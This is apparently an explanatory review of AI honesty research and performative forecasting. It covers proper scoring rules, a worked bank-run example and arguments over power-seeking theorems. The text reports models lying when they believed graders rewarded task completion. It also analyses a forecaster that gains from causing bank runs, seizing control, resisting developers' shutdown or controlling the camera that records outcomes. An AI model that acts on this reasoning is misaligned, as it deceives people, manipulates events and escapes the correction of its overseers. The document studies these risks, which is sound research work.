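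The researchers made copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Much of the late version's honesty depended on what it thought would earn a good score, so testing it only in the second condition might have made it seem reliably honest.

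The same problem could create a false link between honesty and power-seeking. If a model works out that its testers disapprove of both lying and seeking power, it can avoid both during the test. It will then seem to have become both more honest and less power-seeking, even if it has only learned what the testers want to see.

Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may pursue a good score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as future influence. In the second case, looking honest would be a way of seeking power. The experiment can't distinguish these motives, because both make behaviour depend on what the grader rewards. They cite Schoen and colleagues, whose training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

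An agent rewarded for true answers may still be dishonest in situations unlike those in its training, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). The paper defines an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable, which may not be the true one. Developers can check whether an answer is true, but they can't directly check whether it matches the agent's beliefs.

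An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that it matters whether a model is trained to judge its answers by the facts or by its own beliefs. They chose very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually with the same false answer, and trained one version of the model to each standard. The version trained to judge by the facts mostly failed to admit its secret objectives later. The version trained to judge by its beliefs admitted them much more often, even though its training had taught it to call false answers true.

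### Deciding what counts as deception

Researchers have to decide whether a particular false statement is deceptive even if the model isn't trying to impress anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that there are too few clear examples to properly test methods of detecting deliberate, strategic deception.

Some apparent deception may be a learned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

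Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were safe, and described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction. When asked who would probably have written prompts like these, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

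The example comes from a part of MASK that Hu and colleagues also used. Some of the fall in honesty they measured might therefore have occurred because bad training made the models more willing to play a dishonest character, rather than more willing to deceive a real user.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have come to believe this, in which case its statements were false but honest.

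One response is to look for any statement that a model believes is false, whether or not it meant to deceive. But researchers would still need to know what the model believes. Another is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, where it sometimes states an intention to deceive. This can give clear examples in current models, but it misses deception that a model doesn't write down. Smith and colleagues consider both approaches useful but insufficient. They also recommend changing the situation slightly to see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about other people. The experiment with o3 does something similar with the model's beliefs about graders.

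### Measuring power-seeking, and the missing test of a forecaster

Tests of power-seeking can be small and have questionable labels. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automated detector of AI misbehaviour on InstrumentalEval, a power-seeking benchmark that provided only 31 examples, nine of them positive. Changing a single label could move the detector's F1 score by about 0.1. In one scene from MACHIAVELLI, the choice flagged for power was taking an afternoon nap, rather than posing as a rich person on a guest list. A small measured change in power-seeking after honesty training could therefore easily be the result of a labelling error.

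None of these experiments measures power-seeking in a system trained only to forecast. Most use models trained as assistants, which learn to play a particular character and to please the people who rate them. The MACHIAVELLI agents are closer to a forecaster in that they were trained only to increase a score. But they could gain power directly through their moves in a game, whereas a forecaster can gain it only through the effects of the probabilities it gives.

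A more relevant experiment would train systems on forecasting scores alone, in a setting where some forecasts change the outcomes. Researchers could then give the systems chances to gain more influence over events and test whether systems that always report their true beliefs take fewer of those chances.

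## Why accuracy scores can reward changing the outcome

A forecaster rewarded only for accurate probabilities can improve its score by learning more about an event or by making the event easier to predict. Oesterheld and colleagues analysed a forecaster that always gives the forecast with the highest expected score. In their bank-run example, that forecast is false and makes a run almost certain. Requiring honesty would rule out that forecast but not necessarily the run.

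### How scoring rules reward honesty

Let p = (p₁, p₂, …) be a forecast, with one probability for each possible answer. If answer i turns out to be correct, the quadratic score is

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. Higher scores are better. A newspaper that prints a 90% chance of a run scores 0.98 if the run happens and −0.62 if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no question, the quadratic score is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so the two always agree on which forecast is better.

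The logarithmic score looks only at the probability of the correct answer:

S(p, i) = log pᵢ

The logarithmic score is never above zero, and a forecaster that assigns zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Developers already use this score, with the sign reversed, to train language models to predict text.

Both rules also work as rewards for training forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, using a different rule for each copy. On new questions, the original model had an average Brier score of 0.186, while the copies trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores both reached 0.165. All the events had already happened, so no forecast could affect them.

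In that situation, honesty is the best policy. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of "yes" is q₁ and states p₁. Its expected quadratic score is

1 − 2(p₁ − q₁)² − 2q₁(1 − q₁)

The first deduction is an error penalty, which is zero if the forecaster states what it believes. The second is an uncertainty penalty, which depends only on how unpredictable the event is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the Brier score in the same way. If the forecaster can't affect the event, it can't change the uncertainty penalty, so it gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. A forecaster that believes the event has a 60% chance of happening expects a score of 0.52 if it says 60%, but 0.34 if it says 90%.

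*AlphaBet* (2026) calls the difference between what a forecaster reports and what its information supports a "reporting gap". Proper scoring rules reliably encourage a forecaster to close this gap only when its forecasts can't affect events. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy made this assumption explicit in 1956.

### Why certain outcomes score better

An honest forecaster incurs no error penalty, so its expected quadratic score is 1 − 2q₁(1 − q₁). This is 0.5 when the event has a 50% chance, 0.82 when it has a 10% or 90% chance, and 1 when the outcome is certain. The expected logarithmic score also rises, from −0.69 at 50% to 0 at certainty. An honest forecaster therefore scores higher on average when questions are more predictable.

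Plotted against the true chance of an event, an honest forecaster's expected score is a U-shaped curve. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Every proper scoring rule gives a convex curve. If a forecaster always says 30%, its expected score is the average of its score if the event happens and its score if it doesn't, weighted by the true chance of each, so its graph is a straight line. Every other fixed forecast has its own straight line. Honesty always earns the score on the highest line, so the honest forecaster's curve is the upper edge of these lines, which is convex.

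If a scoring rule makes honesty strictly better than any misstatement, the curve of an honest forecaster's expected score against the event's probability must rise towards at least one end, so even a perfectly honest forecaster scores better with some outcomes than with others. With the quadratic and logarithmic scores, the curve rises towards both ends.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

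A performative forecast changes the probability of the event it is about. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), performative predictions are common and occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Sometimes the influence is intended, as when a doctor predicts an illness early to prevent it.

Oesterheld and colleagues describe this influence with a function f, where f(p) gives the probabilities that result once the forecaster has published p. They assume that the forecaster knows f but the people asking for the forecast don't. The uncertainty penalty now depends on f(p), so the forecaster can reduce this penalty by publishing a different number.

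A forecast p is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p, meaning that it is accurate once its own effect is counted. A self-fulfilling forecast need not cause the outcome. For example, a forecast that the sun will rise qualifies. Report honesty requires the forecaster to choose a self-fulfilling forecast. At least one exists if the outcome's probability changes smoothly with the forecast, but there may be none if the probability jumps. Boeken and colleagues give the example of officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid infections above 50%. If the measures always work and infections always spread without them, every forecast is wrong.

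The score-maximising forecast is the one with the highest expected score once its own effect on the outcome is included. This forecast is not always self-fulfilling, and some learning procedures converge on self-fulfilling forecasts instead of maximising the score in this way.

Nobody knows how strongly most public forecasts affect events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which discusses prediction markets on elections, notes that the effect of market prices is hard to isolate because donors and journalists respond to polls and debates at the same time. Prices that make a candidate's victory look certain could help the candidate by attracting donations, or hurt the candidate by leading supporters to stay at home.

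### The bank run, worked through

In the bank example, let p₁ be the printed chance of a run. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that the true chance after publication is

f₁ = p₁ − 3(p₁ − 0.1)(p₁ − 0.6)(p₁ − 0.9)/2

The part after the first minus sign is zero when p₁ is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these are the self-fulfilling forecasts. A forecast between 10% and 60% reassures depositors enough that the true chance ends up below the printed one. If the newspaper prints 30%, for example, the true chance falls to 24.6%. A forecast between 60% and 90% alarms depositors, and the true chance ends up above the printed one.

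The paper gives the function and its three self-fulfilling forecasts. The scores below come from substituting that function into the quadratic score. They illustrate the forecaster's incentives rather than the behaviour of any real bank.

| Printed chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
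| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster gets its best score by printing that a run is certain. This overstates the chance of a run by 5.4 percentage points, but it frightens so many depositors that the outcome becomes easy to predict. The best-scoring forecast is therefore both inaccurate and harmful. The forecaster doesn't need a goal of hurting the bank to choose it, because 100% scores higher than 0% only because panic is slightly more reliable than calm in this example.

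Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster is more cautious, because it would score minus infinity if it declared a run certain and none happened. Its best forecast is about 97.3%, which makes the true chance of a run about 93.7%. The forecast overstates the true chance by less, but a run is still almost as likely.

A small change to an honest forecast can improve its accuracy score. If the newspaper prints 9% instead of the honest 10%, the true chance of a run falls to about 9.6%. The forecast is then wrong by 0.6 percentage points, which lowers the score by less than 0.0001 because the penalty depends on the square of the error. But the lower risk of a run also makes the outcome more predictable, which raises the score by about 0.006.

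*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a blog post that preceded the paper, explains the same incentive with a market. Scoring well under a proper scoring rule is equivalent to trading contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely buys every contract that costs less than 60 cents, and then stands to make money if the event happens. If buying a few more contracts at a small loss would make the event more likely, the trader may gain overall by buying them, even though the price paid no longer matches the trader's belief. The post says such forecasters "essentially act like agents".

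### What report honesty changes

Suppose the developers now perfectly enforce honest reporting, but the forecaster still picks the available forecast with the best score. Only the forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% remain. The forecaster rejects 60%, which scores 0.52. The other two both score 0.82, so it is indifferent between a 10% and a 90% chance of a bank run. They also tie under the logarithmic score.

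Honesty means that depositors can rely on the printed number and that the forecaster no longer gains by declaring a run certain. But the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would make a run unlikely, to the 90% forecast. The two tie only because they are equally far from 50%. If depositors reacted slightly differently, so that the highest self-fulfilling forecast was 91%, that forecast would score 0.836 and the forecaster would choose it every time. Any benefit from outside the question, such as access to bank accounts after a panic, could also break the tie.

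Report honesty protects people much better when there is only one honest forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues use an example of this kind in a proof, and it can be adapted to the bank. Suppose the chance of a run is 20% for any forecast up to 20%, and each percentage point above that adds 0.97 points to the true chance. The only honest forecast is 20%, which scores 0.68. A forecaster free to misreport would instead forecast 100%, which raises the true chance to 97.6% and scores 0.952. That forecast would be only 2.4 points off, but it would make an unlikely run almost certain. Requiring honesty would keep the chance at 20%.

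The two examples differ in how strongly people react to the forecast. If a one-point change in the forecast always moves the true chance by at most some fixed amount smaller than one point, there is exactly one self-fulfilling forecast, and report honesty requires the forecaster to give it. In the first bank example, a one-point change in the forecast can move the true chance by as much as 1.245 points, which allows three self-fulfilling forecasts.

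Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an honest forecaster only where there is a single self-fulfilling forecast and it is desirable. This would remove the problem, but before asking the question, the newspaper would need to know that its readers don't react too strongly and that the one honest answer is a good one.

### How often the best score is dishonest

The bank's response is an invented function, and a different function might reward honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this would be a coincidence. For a yes-or-no question, if the score-maximising forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

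p₁ − f₁ = f₁′ × g / g′

The left-hand side is the forecaster's error. On the right, f₁′ is the rate at which the true chance changes with the forecast, g is the slope of the honest forecaster's score curve, and g′ is the rate at which that slope changes. The error can be zero only if f₁′ is zero, meaning a small change in the forecast doesn't affect the chance of the event, or if g is zero, meaning the score curve is flat at that point, as it is at 50% under the quadratic and logarithmic scores.

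If the response f comes from a smooth random process, the probability that a self-fulfilling forecast also meets one of these conditions is zero, so a score-maximising forecast between the two extremes is almost never honest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same for questions with more than two answers. They also show that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether, because for every such rule there is a response whose only self-fulfilling forecast does not earn the best score.

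The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a case in which the true chance of an event moves part of the way towards the forecast. Forecasters then overstate the chance of events that are more likely than not and understate the chance of the rest. For example, if an event has a 70% chance and that chance moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, a forecaster gets the best expected quadratic score by saying 80%, which makes the true chance 72.5%. The pattern reverses when extreme forecasts make events less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the forecast says the candidate is sure to win.

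Chan also considered penalising forecasters who fail an audit. In the 70% example, an expected penalty equal to the square of the misstatement, measured on the same scale as the Brier score, would lower the forecast from 80% to about 73%. No finite penalty of this kind would lower it to 70%, because a small enough misstatement always improves the expected score by more than the expected penalty. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

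### How large the errors can be

The formula for the error also gives a limit on its size. Let L be the most that the true chance can move for each point of change in the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, a score-maximising forecast can be wrong by at most L/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22 × L under the logarithmic score. If a one-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by a quarter of a point, the error can reach 12.5 percentage points under the quadratic score and between 5 and 6 under the logarithmic score. In simulations where the true chance changed linearly with the forecast, the largest errors matched these limits for all values of L up to one half.

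Limiting a forecast's error does not limit the harm it can do, as the example of the bank with a single honest forecast shows. The score-maximising forecast can differ from the honest one by up to 1/(1 − L) times the error, and this factor grows without limit as L approaches 1.

To test questions with more than two answers, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random responses to forecasts about questions with five possible answers. They stopped 52 calculations that took too long, which left 948. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the resulting probabilities. The average error was 0.100, which could mean overstating one answer by about 9 percentage points and understating each of the other four by about 2. The forecast's average distance from the self-fulfilling forecast was 0.152.

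Half of the errors were below 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. They tended to be larger when forecasts had more influence on the outcome, but they were more closely related to how unevenly the self-fulfilling forecast spread probability across the answers. A forecaster with little influence can therefore still be quite inaccurate if the outcome is already fairly predictable.

These numbers don't show how inaccurate a real forecaster would be, because the responses were random and not based on data about people. The responses were also linear, and a linear response almost always has only one self-fulfilling forecast. The simulations therefore measure how far a forecaster would depart from honesty, but not which of several honest forecasts it would choose. They also cover only one question at a time. According to the blog post, a single yes-or-no forecast may not change the world much,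 but influence could build up over many forecasts.

### Scoring rules that shrink the error

For yes-or-no questions, developers can make the error as small as they like by changing the scoring rule. The error depends on g/g′, so they need a rule under which the slope of the honest forecaster's score changes quickly compared with its size. Oesterheld and colleagues use one that gives an honest forecaster an expected score proportional to

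e^(K × p₁)

where K is a number that the developers choose. The error is then at most L/K. In the first bank example, setting K to 125 keeps it below one percentage point.

This precision makes the rule very hard to use. With K at 125, a small misstatement lowers the expected score about a billion times as much when the true chance is 67% as when it is 50%. An AI trained on such scores might learn almost nothing about events with a chance near 50%, and no one could sensibly pay a human forecaster this way. A different formula won't help much, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a small error must have stakes that vary exponentially.

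With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can guarantee to keep the forecaster's error below a certain minimum, which depends on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. For weak influence, this minimum grows at least in proportion to the influence. The reason is geometric. A forecast over three answers is a point in a triangle, and each rule defines contour lines through that triangle, along which all honest forecasts score the same. Some stretch of contour is always fairly straight. A forecaster that misreports along that stretch loses only a little score, and the outside world's response may move the true probabilities towards a better-scoring part of the triangle. A yes-or-no forecast can only move up or down, so it has no sideways direction in which misreporting loses so little.

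Even where the corrected rule works, it rewards some honest forecasts more than others. An honest forecaster's score rises with p₁, so the forecaster always prefers the self-fulfilling forecast with the highest p₁, which is 90% in the bank example. With K at 125, it would report about 91.3%, and the true chance would be about 90.8%. The correction nearly eliminates the false statement, but the forecaster now strongly prefers the bank run, whereas before 10% and 90% were tied.

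Developers could reverse that preference by letting p₁ stand for "no run", so that the same rule favours the calm outcome. This works if they know which answer is better for every question they ask. But the forecaster would still choose its forecasts for their effects, so it would have report honesty without non-strategic honesty. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, separate code makes this choice, and it can look for the nearest approximation to a self-fulfilling forecast if none exists.

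A commenter on the blog post wondered whether a rule could give every honest forecast the same expected score, perhaps by scoring forecasts in batches. No strictly proper rule that scores one outcome at a time can do this, because its curve can't be flat. Boeken and colleagues later found a way to do it with repeated outcomes. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast for n similar banks and a proportion r of them suffer runs. The forecaster's penalty is

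(r − p₁)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

The first part of the penalty compares the forecast with what happened, and the second removes the share of that difference that comes from chance. On average, the penalty equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. Correct forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster would gain nothing by making runs more predictable.

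The method needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and the same conditions, so it can't be used for one-off events such as a particular election. Other proposals avoid this limit by changing the question or by making several forecasters compete. The method also removes the reward for predictability but gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

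## How influence over outcomes could become a motive for power

A forecaster that causes a bank run to improve its score has changed one outcome but has not yet sought power. It could have a reason to seek power if it had to answer a long series of questions and chose every output to get the highest total score it could. Power could make events more predictable, provide data and computing resources for better forecasts, and let the forecaster stop people from interfering with its future scores. Whether training would produce such a system is a separate question.

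### How power could raise a score

A forecaster can make events more predictable when people react to its forecasts. *Predictors as Agents* gives an example in which an AI predicts whether Alice will publicly denounce Bob or support him. If it predicts that she will denounce him, Bob may spread rumours about her, and she then denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he may try to make peace, and she then supports him. Either forecast could come true, and the AI favours the outcome that is simpler to predict. It gains little from influencing a single quarrel, but it could influence more of the events it has to forecast if more people consulted and trusted it. This gives it a reason to seek a larger audience.

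Data and computing power can improve a forecaster's score even if it has no influence over the events. For example, a forecaster with live access to bank accounts could see a bank run beginning without having caused it. A commenter on *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a post about AI systems that only answer questions, warned that a powerful system seeking the most correct answer might gather knowledge and computing resources to find it. Keeping the system's forecasts secret would not remove this reason to seek power.

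The forecaster's future scores also depend on what people do with it. Developers might switch it off, retrain it or give it harder questions, so it could benefit from being able to stop them. It could also benefit from controlling how people record outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses an AI that predicts what a vault's security camera will show. Its prediction would be the same whether a diamond was still in the vault or a thief had stolen it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. If developers scored a forecaster against such footage, it could get a perfect score by controlling the camera.

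### A hundred coin flips

A small invented example shows how large these incentives could be. Suppose the forecaster will later answer 100 questions that are as unpredictable as coin flips. If it answers honestly, it expects a quadratic score of 0.5 on each, or 50 in total. If it had enough control to make each event 95% predictable, it would expect

1 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.905

on each question, or 90.5 in total. Control is therefore worth 40.5 points.

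Now suppose that a deliberately bad answer to today's question might help it gain that control. The quadratic score runs from −1 to 1, so a single answer can cost at most 2 points. If q is the amount by which the bad answer raises the chance of gaining control, the sacrifice is worthwhile when

40.5 × q > 2

which means that q must be more than about 5%. The cost will often be lower. If today's question is also a coin flip, forecasting 100% lowers the expected score from 0.5 to 0, and q needs to be only a little above 1.2%.

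The result depends on the forecaster's horizon, the number of later questions that count when it chooses its present output. With 1,000 later questions, giving up 2 points now is worthwhile if it raises the chance of control by about 0.5 percentage points. With four, it is never worthwhile, because even certain control would gain only 1.62 points. If only the present question counts, future control has no value to the forecaster.

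Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that a system which makes each prediction as accurate as possible would not turn the world into a supercomputer to help with later ones. A short horizon gives less protection if the forecaster can act before it answers, since extra data could then improve the present forecast. But the forecaster would still need enough time to get that data. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task and might not have time to hack into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help.

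A short horizon may also fail if the forecaster reasons about copies of itself. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider a system that wants only its present answer to be accurate, but treats its own choice as evidence of what its copies choose. It might accept a slightly worse score to make another copy's question easier, because this would suggest that other copies had done the same for it. If each copy gains more from this help than it loses by giving it, they all score better.

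### How report honesty changes the calculation

Report honesty rules out a deliberately false answer, but the forecaster may still have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. In the bank example, the 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well, so the forecaster will prefer 90% if it even slightly increases the chance of gaining control.

An honest forecaster might accept a lower score on one question to gain control over later ones. The third self-fulfilling forecast, 60%, scores 0.3 points less than the other two. With 100 coin-flip questions to come, printing it would still be worthwhile if it raised the chance of control by more than about 0.74%. The forecaster would have told depositors the true risk while deliberately making the outcome harder to predict so that it could gain power.

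Honesty doesn't reduce the value of control either, because once events are 95% predictable, the forecaster can earn its 0.905 on each question by reporting exactly what it believes. But honesty does limit how the forecaster can gain control. If today's question has only one self-fulfilling forecast, an honest forecaster can't use its answer to do so.

Rubi and Johannes also consider a forecaster that normally optimises only for accuracy on the present question but, when forecasts are equally good, chooses the one that most improves its future accuracy. They think such a forecaster would be dangerous but is unlikely, because it isn't clear how training would produce one. A forecaster with a short horizon would more likely give the first self-fulfilling forecast it found or, if it knew of several, the one with the best expected score.

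### Whether the forecaster would want more questions

Whether a forecaster optimising its total score has an incentive to keep working depends on how the score is defined. Rubi and Johannes point out that a system maximising its total accuracy would have an incentive to seek a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones, while one minimising its total inaccuracy would have an incentive to avoid questions altogether.

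In the coin-flip example, the quadratic and Brier scores favour the same answer for any single forecast. But the forecaster wants to collect the points that the quadratic score awards and to avoid the penalties that the Brier score imposes.

| Future questions | Total quadratic score (higher is better) | Total Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 coin flips | 50 | 25 |
| 100 events made 95% predictable | 90.5 | 4.75 |
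| None, because the forecaster is off | 0 | 0 |

A forecaster that adds up quadratic scores loses 50 points if developers switch it off, so it has a reason to resist. A forecaster that adds up Brier scores does best when nobody asks it anything, so it might seek the power to stop people from asking. In both cases, Rubi and Johannes argue, the forecaster may sacrifice accuracy now to get the future it prefers.

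A motive to influence an event can also arise after a system has forecast it. The system might care about how accurate its forecast turns out to be, as well as how accurate it expected to be when it made the forecast. If it can later affect the event, it would try to make the forecast come true. A forecaster that honestly gave a bank run a 90% chance could then benefit from causing the run, even if it had no such plan at the time.

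### The Predict-O-Matic

A forecaster's influence can also grow without anyone planning it. In "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", an October 2019 story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, the characters discuss a machine trained to make accurate predictions. An engineer observes that the machine doesn't separate its answer to a question from its forecast of what will happen. Asking how likely an event is, given that the machine predicts it, then becomes like asking how likely the event is given that it happens, which is always 100%. A mathematician suggests that the machine might never settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its predictions could cycle or wander indefinitely.

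In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) doubted that a forecasting machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might include something called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but the machine need not treat this as itself. John_Maxwell offered a prize for explaining how such a machine could still go wrong.

In the discussion that followed, Demski described a user who often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then does what it predicts if they can. This makes the user a little more predictable. The machine learns the new patterns, especially which predictions work best as suggestions, and the user becomes more predictable still, though nobody intended this. Demski added that a machine which partly predicted this process might start with the predictions that the process would eventually have led to.

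A machine in this position has power over the user, because it can get them to do many different things by predicting that they will. It need not have deceived them, since its predictions may all have been accurate. If it also maximises its total score over many questions, it has a reason to keep this user dependent on it and to find others like them.

### The worst case

Hubinger and colleagues warn that a highly predictable world may be a very bad one, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes this as a possible existential risk. The danger doesn't depend on a long horizon, since making an outcome more certain improves even a single score. An accuracy score also doesn't penalise the harm this might do.

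Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refuse to act on forecasts that would lead to disaster, this only gives the forecaster a reason to look for predictable futures that seem good, and that people may be bad at judging complicated futures far ahead. People may also help to cause an outcome they can see is bad. If a trusted AI predicts that share prices will fall, each investor is better off selling, even though they would all prefer prices to rise.

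Rubi and Johannes are somewhat less worried about forecasts that merely look good, because a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. Once it does, the forecaster may gain nothing by making the future look even better in ways that make it worse.

Killing people would also be an extreme way to improve a score. The forecaster only needs the events it forecasts to be predictable, and Demski's user became predictable by forming regular habits. If the forecaster adds up quadratic scores, it also needs somebody to keep asking questions and recording the outcomes, although machines might eventually do both. If it adds up penalties, it would score best if the questions stopped. A score-maximising forecaster would therefore not usually aim for the worst case, but preventing that case would require something other than the score.

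### What the theorems prove

The coin-flip example starts from a known goal. Other researchers have asked whether power would be useful for most goals. If so, people could predict that an AI would seek power even if they didn't know its goal.

Turner and colleagues answer this by counting goals. Suppose an agent can either shut down and stay in that state permanently, or keep running and settle in one of two other states, A and B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutting down is best in two of them and A or B is best in the other four, so the agent should keep running under most assignments.

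Their theorem extends this reasoning to much larger problems. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures that includes a copy of every future available after a second action, with the states relabelled. If the agent can't reach these futures in any other way, the first action is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, extends the argument to agents that don't always choose the best action, as long as changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes.

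These theorems are most useful when people know nothing about an AI's goal. A score-maximising forecaster has a specified goal, so people can calculate its incentives directly. Some versions of that goal don't follow the usual pattern. For example, a forecaster that adds up Brier scores would choose to shut down.

### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the number of possible goals that favour seeking power is little evidence about the AI systems people will build, because developers don't choose goals at random. He imagines someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the correct moral values of these four acts were shuffled among them, most of the resulting arrangements would favour harming her, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to do so.

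He also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. He calls this Dreamland. If it is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. A sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland is hardly different from being shut down, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to whether it would resist shutdown. If the agent would enter Dreamland anyway, developers have an easy way to make it harmless.

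A score-maximising forecaster would value Dreamland according to the scores it could get there. An endless supply of trivial questions might satisfy its objective, but it would then have a reason to protect that supply.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) bases its argument on the difference between finding power useful and pursuing it at any cost. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity's survival or control of its future, one would have to show that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

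This objection has little force against a forecaster whose only goal is a good score, since it has no other values to restrain it. But it casts doubt on whether developers would end up with such a system. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. A forecaster might predict the same moral judgement without acting on it, so this kind of answer is weaker evidence about a system trained only for accuracy.

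How much power the forecaster would seek also depends on how much its score can still improve. The quadratic score can't exceed 1 on any question, so once the forecaster expects 0.905 on each of 100 questions, perfect control would add only 9.5 points. It would then have much less reason to take further risks than when control would have added 40.5 points, unless it expected many more questions.

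### When power is a predictive goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities its choices can produce for different outcomes. If one position offers every choice available in another, plus some extra ones, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's choices in every direction, almost every such agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

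Money, energy and computing power could come close to this ideal because they help with a wide range of goals. Free information never leaves an agent with fewer choices, since the agent can ignore it. Tarsney's results therefore support the idea that a forecaster would seek data and computing power, but they don't imply that it must take power from anyone else. A forecaster could use a copy of the banks' records while the banks kept the originals, although two systems can't use the same computer chips at full capacity at once.

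Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose in every case. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 50% and leave the others at about 17% each. An agent that fears one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, because it can eliminate the outcome it fears. An agent that wants one outcome and dislikes the rest equally prefers the second, because it gets a 50% chance of the outcome it wants. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goals therefore can't predict which position it will choose.

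The trade-off disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no other position could be better, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is a better guide to the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of getting close to absolute power. It may be little help in predicting the behaviour of systems with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and means giving up other things.

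The newspaper's forecaster is in the latter kind of world. A larger readership would give it more influence, but might also bring closer scrutiny from regulators. Tarsney's general results aren't enough to determine whether it would accept that trade-off, which depends on how its score is calculated and how likely the regulators are to intervene.

### Weighing the alternatives

Carlsmith argues that one has to compare an AI's best plan for gaining power with the best thing it could do instead, not just show that it would have some use for power. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she would want the money if she had to go on the run, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

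The possibility of failure greatly changes the coin-flip example. Suppose developers switch the forecaster off if it tries to gain control and fails. It would then lose the 50 points it could have earned honestly. If q is now the attempt's chance of success, and today's forecast costs nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only when

90.5 × q > 50

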